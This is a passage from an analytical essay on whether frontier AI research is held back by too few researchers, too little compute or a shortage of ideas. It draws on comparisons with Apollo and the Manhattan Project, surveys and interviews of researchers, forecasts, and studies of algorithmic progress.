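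That is surely too high, since wages have risen faster than prices and a large part of the money becomes profit. But the total would fall below NASA's 411,000 only if spending per job exceeded about $1.8 million a year. Nvidia's revenue per employee is higher than that (about $3.6 million in its 2025 financial year), but construction companies and server factories take in far less. The wider AI workforce is therefore probably larger than NASA's was at its peak, though it is spread across many countries and employers.

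The ranking depends on whom we count. If we compare AI's research staff with everyone employed on the older programmes, AI comes a distant third behind NASA and the Manhattan Project. If we include manufacturing and construction workers for all three, AI probably comes first. If we count only scientists and engineers, NASA comes first and AI is probably second. This last comparison slightly favours NASA, because its figure includes engineers at the companies that supplied its equipment. If Zeki's ten companies don't already include Nvidia, adding Nvidia's research and development staff would raise the AI figure to around 48,000, about three-quarters of the 63,000 who worked on crewed flight.

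There is no natural cutoff for whom to count. By Wellerstein's figures, the Manhattan Project had about 0.2 percent of the American workforce on its payroll at its peak. One of his readers argued that the total should also include suppliers, guards, cooks and housing builders, and guessed that this could raise it to 10 percent.

### Money per researcher

Dividing $725 billion by 20,900 people gives $34.7 million per researcher a year. Dividing NASA's 1966 appropriation by its 91,700 scientists and engineers gives about $56,000 per person, or around $680,000 in 2025 dollars. On these figures, spending per frontier AI researcher is about 50 times what it was per NASA scientist or engineer at the height of Apollo.

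The AI figure greatly overstates spending on research. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents capacity to customers and also runs Gemini for companies. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, which took about half of its AI compute in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Developers also have to split their own share of compute between customers and research.

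The division itself also has problems. The money comes from four companies and the researchers from ten, and the two groups only partly overlap. Anthropic's researchers use chips that Amazon and Google bought, while SpaceXAI owns most of its own. Data centres and chips last for years, so their full purchase price shouldn't count as one year's cost.

If half of the investment goes to frontier developers, half of their compute goes to research, and half of the remaining cost belongs to the current year, the figure falls to about $4.3 million per researcher. All three fractions are assumptions, and the share that goes to research could easily be much lower. The result is still about six times NASA's figure, even though it excludes the AI researchers' salaries, while NASA's appropriation covered nearly everything the agency bought.

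Frontier research is therefore very likely more capital-intensive than Apollo was, even after large corrections. But an average like this can't show whether computing power or people are in short supply at the margin, so it doesn't establish that the companies have too few people to use their computing power.

### A national AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much compute such a project could use. They assumed that the US government would start it, pool the computing power now held by private companies, and spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. In 2025 dollars, that would be $122 billion a year for the Manhattan Project's share and $244 billion for Apollo's.

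Berg and Ho take the higher sum for three years and set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware. They assume that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30 percent a year, and that a training run uses the chips at 40 percent of their capacity for 100 days. This gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A second method, which extends the trend in Nvidia's sales, gives about 3 × 10²⁹. They settle on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but they think a determined government could supply it.

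The project would bring such a run forward by about two years. Merging the companies' compute would alone account for about one of those years, since it would give the largest project four or five times as much compute as it would otherwise have.

This calculation doesn't include the number of researchers. Berg and Ho warn that such a large jump normally requires smaller trial runs, which take time however much money is available. They suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. If the same happened at a scale hundreds of times larger, the compute could be ready long before people knew how to use it well. Their two-year gain is in compute, and progress in capability might speed up by less.

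The estimate dates from July 2025, and private spending has since passed its upper figure of $244 billion a year, which Berg and Ho based on NASA's peak spending. The four companies planned to invest about three times that amount in 2026. Even if only half of their investment went to frontier AI, it would exceed the budget of a national project on the scale of Apollo. However, the companies have not merged their compute and staff, as a national project would.

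### Does Apollo's size show that AI is understaffed?

Apollo took about 400,000 people, including factory workers, while the companies pursuing AGI have 20,900 researchers, a figure that excludes factory workers. Counting only the scientists and engineers who worked on crewed flight reduces the gap from a factor of about 20 to a factor of 3. One argument for a shortage is that AGI is at least as difficult and important as a Moon landing, so the companies pursuing it must need many more researchers. Whether the smaller gap supports this argument depends on three premises.

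One assumption behind the comparison is that the tasks are similar. By 1961 NASA could describe a Moon landing in enough detail to divide the work among contractors. The Saturn rockets alone involved more than 250 subcontractors and millions of parts, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. The Manhattan Project had about half a century of atomic science to draw on. Stine gives its original estimate as $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and it cost about 15 times that, so even a project with a known goal and known physics can cost far more than expected.

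AGI has no agreed specification. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a huge project could greatly shorten the remaining time once the theory is good enough to show a clear route. Before that point, extra people would have no agreed list of parts to work on. People disagree about whether AI has reached that point. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, a partial route already exists and more people could help to follow it. But Apollo is a poor guide to how many people should work on AGI if it needs an idea that nobody has had.

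The argument also assumes a comparable need for labour, which is its weakest point. Thousands of people had to build and test each Saturn rocket, whereas a company can copy a trained model onto another set of chips at almost no cost. Most of the physical work in AI goes into chips and data centres, industries that already have enormous workforces. The Manhattan Project also needed more people because its leaders built plants for both uranium and plutonium, not knowing which bomb fuel they could produce in time. AI laboratories try out competing methods too, but usually in small training runs on shared machines, which take far fewer people than building a second plant.

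Finally, the argument treats the AI industry as one project with one goal. For both Apollo and the Manhattan Project, the government set the goal and was the main customer. Stine contrasts them with federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. That research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than Apollo, but has a much poorer reputation. She points out that it had several goals, some of them conflicting, and that its results had to succeed commercially. However, the comparison has only three cases, and energy research received just 0.1 percent of GDP in its peak year, much less than the other two programmes did in theirs. Low annual funding, as well as lack of focus, could explain its disappointments.

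In this respect the AI companies look more like energy research than like Apollo. They have to sell products while they pursue AGI, and each defines AGI differently. The 20,900 researchers average about 2,100 per company, and because the companies compete and keep their methods secret, they must often solve the same problems separately. This gives the argument some support, because the number of people working together on any one system is much smaller than the total. But hiring more people at every company would increase duplicated work as well as new work, and the companies might achieve more with the same staff by sharing results.

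Apollo is also a questionable standard because NASA needed its 411,000 jobs to meet a political deadline with a very large budget, and nobody knows how much later the landing would have come with 300,000. Comparing AI with a different programme can reverse the conclusion. The Human Genome Project had about 2,800 credited contributors over 13 years, while frontier AI has more than seven times as many research staff at once, so by that standard AI would look heavily overstaffed.

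## What AI researchers say limits their work

Several groups have asked AI researchers what limits their work. Researchers at least know what held up their own last project, whereas comparisons with Apollo or the Human Genome Project can't show whether AI companies are short of people. Most respondents work outside the frontier developers, and their answers depend heavily on whether the question is about one project or the whole field.

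### What holds up individual projects

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States. CSET wanted to know whether researchers agreed that they lacked compute above all, which was the belief behind proposals at the time to spend $2.25 billion on a national AI research resource. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) reports 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry. CSET had contact details for about 31,000 people, so if it invited them all, fewer than 2 percent replied.

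Respondents picked the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute and 51 percent of unique data. This gap is weak evidence of a talent shortage, because hardly anyone would call skill unimportant to a successful project, and a team that rates it as important may already have all the skill it needs.

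CSET also asked people what they would buy first if their project's budget doubled, which is much closer to asking about the binding constraint because it concerns the next dollar. Hiring researchers, programmers or engineers came first for 52 percent. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. But the answers also depend on what people already get without paying for it. Among academics, 82 percent used computers on their own premises, which their institutions had often already bought. When CSET asked what the government could usefully provide, 268 people chose compute and only 148 chose technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people prefer flexible help, since a researcher can use compute for any calculation but might not want the staff on offer.

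Over the previous two years, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and these differences were statistically significant. They had revised projects about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers, and 76 percent had done so at least "sometimes" because they had too little compute. This may be because compute is easier to economise on. A team with half the chips it wanted can train a smaller model, but it may have to give up if it lacks the one person who understands the method.

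Such figures miss some shortages. In the survey, 43 percent of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute. They may have had enough compute, or they may have stopped considering projects that needed more than they had. Compute had determined one respondent's choice of topic without ever stopping a project. This person wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and thought there were several lifetimes of such work.

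The heaviest users of compute worried more than other respondents about having enough in future, and they more often changed their plans because they lacked it. According to CSET's summary, they also more often made compute their first priority for extra money. Some of this is self-selection, since people who like large experiments choose fields that need them. But people who build frontier models are heavy users by definition, so the heavy users' answers matter more here than everyone else's.

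Even these heavy users were probably far from the frontier. Gelles and colleagues put everyone who had used more than 50,000 GPU-hours on a project into a single group, because there were so few. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip, so a training run that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days takes 24 million GPU-hours. Respondents in industry reported using about as many GPU-hours as academics, which suggests that few of them trained the largest models. Gelles and colleagues concluded that compute was limiting progress towards more general models, but that this affected only a small minority of AI researchers. The survey is good evidence that most American AI researchers in 2022 felt a shortage of people more than a shortage of compute, but it is poor evidence about OpenAI or DeepMind.

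### What drove progress in the whole field

A year later AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked a broader question in a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. The survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked respondents how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if only half as much of a given input had been available. The five inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

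Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have had the smallest effect. But they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, and individual estimates varied widely. Grace and colleagues say the fairly even results are evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

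The ranking is also less secure than you would expect from the number of respondents, because the question did not specify the same cut for every input. To match earlier surveys, Grace and colleagues asked what would have happened if computing costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the cost of a calculation actually fell to a hundredth of its old level over ten years, half as far would mean a fall to a tenth, so by the end of the decade each dollar would buy a tenth as much computing as it really did. Researcher effort would only have halved. This difference alone might have put computing first.

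The inputs also overlap. Halving the funding would have meant fewer researchers and therefore less progress in algorithms. It is odd to treat researchers' effort and the algorithms they invent as separate inputs, and respondents may have handled this in different ways.

Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because many more than they expected answered 0 percent, meaning no difference, or 100 percent, meaning that all progress would have been lost. For example, someone who thought that 10 percent of progress would have been lost might have answered 90 percent, the share that would have remained.

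Even a perfectly understood answer would not identify the binding constraint, because halving an input can do harm even when adding more of it would not help. For example, if each researcher prepares one experiment a month, a laboratory with 8 researchers and enough compute for 5 experiments a month can run 5. Losing half its researchers would reduce that to 4, but hiring a ninth would not increase it.

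AI Impacts may have asked the same question again in its fourth survey, since it tends to reuse its questions. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, covers when researchers expect advanced AI and how much they fear it, but gives no result on inputs. Even if the survey repeated the question, we would learn little about frontier developers from the answers. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the survey think it probably under-represents people at those companies, which publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

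### How both surveys can be right

CSET's respondents put talent first for their own projects but compute first for AI as a whole. When asked about the field over the previous decade, 59 percent strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress, and only 32 percent said the same of more researchers. Their answers therefore don't necessarily conflict with those of AI Impacts' respondents, who put computing first.

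These findings are compatible because the first survey's budget question was about researchers' immediate problems, while the second survey was about a decade of change. A professor with three students and a server can't affect the price of chips. When chips get cheaper, the professor and everyone else can run larger experiments, and over ten years this may change the field more than anything else. But in any given month, the professor's problem is finding a fourth student who can write the code.

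The two surveys' questions about people also covered different things. CSET's "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" describes quality, while "researcher effort" in the AI Impacts survey suggests quantity. Someone could reasonably believe both that a project needs one exceptional person and that the field would have lost little with half as many researchers. Those beliefs would fit a shortage of exceptional researchers better than a shortage of researchers overall.

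CSET's respondents expected compute to matter less over the following decade and algorithms to matter more. The share who strongly agreed that compute would drive progress was 40 percent, down from 59 percent for the previous decade, while the share for better algorithms rose from 31 to 53 percent. The share for more researchers hardly changed, from 32 to 35 percent. If the respondents were right, the field increasingly needs good ideas, but they didn't think a larger workforce was the main way to get them.

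### Interviews with people at frontier companies

Forethought asked its five interviewees, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, every copy as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. The company would get whatever extra compute it needed to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

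If progress depended only on labour, it would be 900 times as fast. The interviewees guessed that it would be about 2 to 20 times as fast, though they called their guesses highly uncertain. Most thought the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. The table converts their individual estimates into multiples of the normal speed.

| Interviewee | One large past project | 3 to 5 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Longer periods |
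|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 2× to 2.5× | 3× over 30 years |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | 3.3× | Not given | Not given |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, perhaps far more | Not given | Not given | 20× over 60 years |
| 4 | 10× | 10× | 2.5× to 3.3× | Not given |
| 5 | Not given | 3× | 5× to 10× | Not given |

The interviewees also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink over time. The fourth thought it would shrink, from 10× over three years of progress to about 3× over ten. The first and fifth thought it would grow. One interviewee argued that the copies would use up the easy improvements and then face diminishing returns without more compute. Another thought that a discovery on the scale of the Transformer was likely within 3 to 10 years, and that abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

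Much of the disagreement is about how much more researchers with good judgement can learn from a fixed amount of compute. Forethought asked what would happen if the copies ran every experiment at the smallest scale that could answer the question. The first interviewee thought experiments would go 5 percent faster, and the third thought they would go ten times faster. These two also gave the lowest and highest estimates of overall progress. Interviewees also disagreed about coordination. The fifth thought that allocating people and chips better between teams would speed up a project by 5 percent, while the third thought it would do so by 10 to 100 times but stressed how uncertain this was.

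These guesses give a very rough estimate of the effect of hiring. A 900-fold increase in labour is nearly ten doublings. If every doubling helped by the same proportion, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times would mean that doubling the research staff made progress about 7 to 36 percent faster. The first doubling could help more than this, since compute becomes scarcer as labour grows and early doublings would therefore probably help more than later ones. But hiring could also help less than the estimate suggests, because a company with 30 times the staff might need 30 times as many meetings, which people who think 30 times as fast would not. None of the five interviewees made this calculation, and they might not accept it.

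Forethought sampled only five people, whom it found through its authors' professional networks, and it thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. But the five had worked inside such companies, which few of CSET's respondents can have done, and they mostly named compute as the constraint.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with a larger group, held in August and September 2025. The 25 participants included 7 researchers at frontier companies and 4 who had left one. When asked what might stand in the way of AI that does AI research by itself, 16 participants named possible constraints. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some participants considered compute an engineering problem that more spending would solve, while others saw physical limits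 that could rule out explosive growth.

One frontier researcher named human time rather than compute, saying that once models could judge their own answers well enough, "one massive binding constraint, which is human time" would disappear. That remark is about the present, whereas most of the comments about compute were about a future in which AI has already made research labour abundant. People would naturally expect something other than labour to be scarce in that future. The same caution applies to Forethought's interviews, because a person could think that compute would limit a company with 900 times the labour and still want to hire more colleagues today.

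Among the participants, researchers at frontier companies mostly expected to reach automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce plenty of ideas. If those two are right, research taste would remain scarce even after coding takes little effort.

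Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom declined, and deliberately sought out contrasting views. Only one member of the team sorted the comments into themes. The counts are therefore useful for showing which arguments researchers make, but 11 interviews out of 25 can't be used to estimate what share of the field thinks compute is the constraint.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey from Anthropic, found that 59 percent of the company's staff said AI cut the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use AI at work. More than half of Anthropic's staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030. These findings concern labour and do not show what else limits research, and they cover all kinds of staff at a company that sells AI. They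 are another sign that the 2024 interviews are out of date, though measured effects of AI agents are a better guide to how much time people save.

### Would forecasters expect faster progress?

In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 people with experience forecasting AI and 10 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions on other subjects. They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

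The median expert gave a threefold acceleration in the time available a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. Both groups then gave forecasts supposing that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 percent. The experts put the chance above 50 percent only when they supposed that a panel of specialists had agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

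This only weakly supports the view that labour alone would not be enough. A threefold acceleration of effective compute is hard to achieve because effective compute includes hardware, and both groups doubted that growth in hardware would speed up much. Suppose hardware and better methods normally contribute equally to growth on a logarithmic scale. If hardware kept its old pace, methods would have to improve five times as fast for effective compute to grow three times as fast. A participant could expect AI labour to double or triple the rate of algorithmic progress and still answer no. Some participants would also answer no because they expected the acceleration to come after the 2029 deadline.

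The experts' credentials and record are also reasons for caution. METR's eight experts were not representative of AI specialists, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. AI forecasters have also often been too conservative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on a larger panel predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one edition of the problems. People who underestimate how fast models improve may also underestimate what abundant AI labour would do, although a programming test provides no evidence about compute.

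### Shortages that researchers can't see

Researchers can describe the shortages that interrupt their work, but they don't notice some other constraints. If two rival companies spend a month on the same experiment and keep their results secret, neither team knows that the work was duplicated. CSET asked about projects that people had dropped for lack of compute, data or researchers, and AI Impacts asked about five inputs. Neither asked about coordination, so we can't tell from their results how much it matters.

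A lack of ideas is also hard to report because researchers can count the experiments waiting for chips but not the methods nobody has thought of. Someone with a long queue of mediocre experiments may sincerely blame a shortage of chips when one better idea would have made most of the queue unnecessary.

People also tend to want more of what they don't pay for. Team leaders at large companies usually get chips and staff from a central budget, so they have reason to tell management they need more of both. The people who set the budget have to choose between the two, so their answers would be more informative. None of these studies reports their answers separately, and companies would be reluctant to let them discuss company plans in public.

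Outsiders know little about what limits research at the companies that matter most. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines whether governments could enforce limits on such research, states that the extent to which compute constrains it "is not publicly established". Estimates from company spending have not settled the question either, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite answers under two different models. A laboratory could learn more by giving extra chips to some randomly chosen teams and an extra researcher to others, then comparing their results a few months later.

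## Where past advances came from, and whether ideas are scarce

Past advances offer a way to test whether ideas are scarce without relying on researchers' own accounts. If good ideas are scarce, developers should have adopted new ones almost immediately, whereas if good ideas are plentiful, some of the best should have gone unused for years for lack of people or compute.

### Two views of what is missing

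Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks ideas have become scarce. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by adding compute and data. This was a much safer investment than research, so everyone started to do the same thing, and he said there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, so he expects a return to research, this time with big computers.

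Sutskever thinks ideas are the constraint now, though they weren't always. In the 1990s, he said, researchers had good ideas but their computers were too small to convince anyone. He thinks computers are now big enough, and points out that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. His company, SSI, has a stake in this argument, since it had raised $3 billion and, as Patel replied, OpenAI reportedly spent more than that on experiments every year. Patel also objected that the Transformer became famous only after it had worked at higher and higher levels of compute. Sutskever agreed, but maintained that a really different method can be shown to work without the largest possible computer.

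Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025, thinks the industry has chosen the wrong idea. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called the claim that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants to build world models, which predict the effects of actions on the world and can therefore be used to plan. DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching* quotes his complaint about a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley that leaves little room for other approaches. LeCun's new company has raised over $1 billion to pursue world models, so he isn't neutral either. His complaint differs from Sutskever's because he already has an idea and thinks that people and money are going elsewhere. If he is right, frontier developers could double their research staff and gain little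 unless the new researchers worked on something new.

Other people in the industry say they have plenty of ideas. Carrigan's *The chaotic reality of contemporary AI labs* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta's advertising team had more good ideas than it had compute to test. That team also needs groups of users for its tests, so his remark is weak evidence about frontier models. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's frontier model Gemini, guessed in 2024 that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times as fast. Forethought's interviewees, considering a scenario with abundant AI labour, also mostly named the wait for experiments as the bottleneck.

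These claims conflict less than they seem to, because by "ideas" Zuckerberg meant changes worth testing, while Sutskever meant new directions for the whole field. Many changes worth testing also fail at large scale, as Epoch AI notes, citing Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5.

### Four advances and what they waited for

Eight researchers at Google published the Transformer in June 2017. Its main component, attention, lets a model weigh the other words in a text by their relevance to the word it is processing. Three academics had introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, as an addition to networks that read one word at a time. The Google team dropped the word-by-word reading, so chips could process a whole passage at once. Developers adopted the design quickly, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later, but it took several more years and much larger models to show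 how good it was.

Research on compute-optimal scaling examines how large a model a developer should build with a fixed amount of compute, and how much text to train it on. In 2020, ten researchers, most of them at OpenAI, concluded that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. By their formula, a developer with 100 times the compute should build a model about 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Two years later, 22 researchers at DeepMind found that, for the same increase in compute, model size and training text should each grow about tenfold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later work traced the original error partly to the small size of the test models.

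DeepMind corrected that error by training more than 400 models to answer a question that anyone in the field could have asked. Its new model, Chinchilla, outperformed an older DeepMind model that was four times as large and trained with about the same compute. Google reported in 2023 that it had confirmed the result when developing PaLM 2, its leading model at the time.

Training models on chains of reasoning took longer to catch on. In 2017, four researchers at DeepMind and Oxford trained a model to write out the steps for solving algebra problems. In March 2022, four others from Stanford and Google published STaR, a method in which a model attempts many problems and then trains on the chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer. OpenAI released the first version of its reasoning model o1 two and a half years later.

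STaR trains a model on its own correct answers, so it can't teach a model that never gets any right. That may explain much of the wait for reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks such training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, even though people could have had the idea then.

Of these ideas, mixture-of-experts took the longest to go from proposal to use in leading models. Such a model contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so developers can make it much larger without a matching increase in compute. Four researchers proposed the principle in 1991. In 2017 a team of seven, mostly at Google, used it in a language model with up to 137 billion adjustable numbers, far more than other models had at the time. Google confirmed in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used the method, and unconfirmed press reports in 2023 said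 that GPT-4 did too. Between the 1991 proposal and these models, engineers needed chips with more memory and faster connections, as well as ways to keep a model from sending all its text to the same few networks.

| Advance | Authors of the main papers | First form of the idea | Use in frontier models | What it waited for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8 (2017) | 2014, attention | 2018 | Little at first; larger models to show its full value |
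| Compute-optimal scaling | 10 (2020), 22 (2022) | 2020 | 2022 to 2023 | Compute for hundreds of test runs |
| Training on chains of reasoning | 4 (2017), 4 (2022) | 2017 | 2024 | Models good enough to learn from their own answers |
| Mixture-of-experts | 4 (1991), 7 (2017) | 1991 | 2023 or 2024 | Better hardware and stable training |

None of these papers had more than 22 authors, and for three of the four advances, somebody had the basic idea well before anyone could make full use of it. That supports the view that ideas are plentiful. But a list of successes is a biased sample, because it leaves out the methods that failed and those nobody has found. Sutskever is worried about the undiscovered ones. The author counts also understate the labour involved, since hundreds of people helped turn these methods into products.

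Noam Shazeer co-wrote both of Google's 2017 papers, and the company later paid billions to bring him back. Contributing to two major advances in a year could be a sign of rare research taste. But he also worked at one of the few companies with enough chips to test such ideas, so we can't tell from his record whether talent or compute mattered more.

### How much came from a few ideas

An earlier study estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They measured each one's efficiency gain, which they call a compute-equivalent gain.

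They began with ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see how much worse it becomes. They trained versions of a small Transformer, each with one component changed (such as the way it keeps track of word order), and measured how much compute each needed to reach a fixed level of error. Most changes made less than a 2× difference, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7× improvement over an LSTM, the standard kind of language model before the Transformer, but all the changes together produced only 7.9×. Even with published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the total was less than 100×, far below 22,000×.

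The missing gains could come from innovations that help more when developers use more compute. To test this, the team trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without several improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. The modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one stayed about the same at every size. Its advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× at a modest level of performance to 29× at a higher one.

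Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the scale of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. At that scale the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was worth 352×, compute-optimal scaling 3.7× and everything else in their analysis 2.6×. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

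share of the two largest changes = log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88 percent

By this measure, two changes account for nearly all the progress the team could explain, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72 percent. The explained gains total 3,360×, which is short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. The remainder might come from better data or from many small innovations that the study missed.

The 88 percent figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the team extended the trend to models that used over 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gains if the difference between the trends is 25 percent larger or smaller than they measured. They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' results,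 since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

If the extrapolation is even roughly right, it helps explain why both camps can point to good evidence. Only a couple of ideas in a decade made an enormous difference, as Sutskever would expect. But someone who tested the Transformer on a tiny computer would have seen a useful improvement and could easily have missed that, at larger scales, it would be worth hundreds of times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some valuable methods might even make small models worse. A laboratory short of compute could therefore already have a valuable idea and discard it.

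The same study shows how measured algorithmic progress could stay rapid for years without researchers finding any new ideas. If developers keep the same model design (a Transformer with mixture-of-experts) and only train with more compute each year, their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. Their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×.

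### Better data, and what nobody has measured

Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on training data, which may be a serious gap. An experiment from September 2026 tested combinations of the best-known public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 on small models. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Small models probably benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered text, so data may matter less at the frontier. The experiment also didn't cover reasoning training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

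If data is that important, the dispute about ideas leaves out a large part of research. People can try to improve a text collection by filtering it, training a model on the result, comparing that model with the previous one, and repeating the process. This takes judgement, but mostly staff and compute.

Epoch AI thinks that data and scale both matter, but isn't sure that together they explain the speed of progress. Its best guess is that efficiency improves 10× a year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen roughly a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, though the two models are not very different in design. Scaling up old ideas can't be the whole explanation either, because models improved in the year before Epoch AI's analysis even though training compute didn't grow much.

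The rate of progress is very uncertain. Published estimates, including their error ranges, run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Most also assume that all laboratories are equally good at any given time, and correcting for this could make the rate in one well-known estimate up to nine times slower. Too little public data exists to estimate a trend for the further training that turns a basic model into a reasoning model. Epoch AI also considers it an open question how strong the compute constraint is. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether progress in the methods that matter most today comes from many small ideas or a few large ones.

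### Do ideas get harder to find?

Even if ideas are plentiful now, researchers may have to work harder for each new one. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided progress into two parts:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

If research effort rises and the rate of progress stays the same, research productivity must have fallen. Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is computer chips. From the early 1970s to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. They calculated that keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort by the end as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halved about every 13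 years.

There were about 21.5 doublings in those 43 years, so each one took roughly 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If AI research became harder at the same rate per doubling, its growing staff might well keep up. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves 10× a year, or 3.3 doublings, so the field would need about 55 percent more research effort every year to hold its pace. It would need only 14 percent more each year if the true rate is 2×, but more than double the previous year's effort if it is 50×.

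If research staff doubled every year, their growth would exceed the central figure and progress would speed up. By Zeki's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown about that fast or faster, but DeepMind's growth would not be enough if DeepMind had to rely on its own discoveries. No workforce can keep doubling every year for long. If the 20,900 researchers at the ten companies did so, after nine years they would outnumber all the researchers in the world today. Progress would then slow unless AI systems took over much of the work, even if the companies had no trouble hiring until then.

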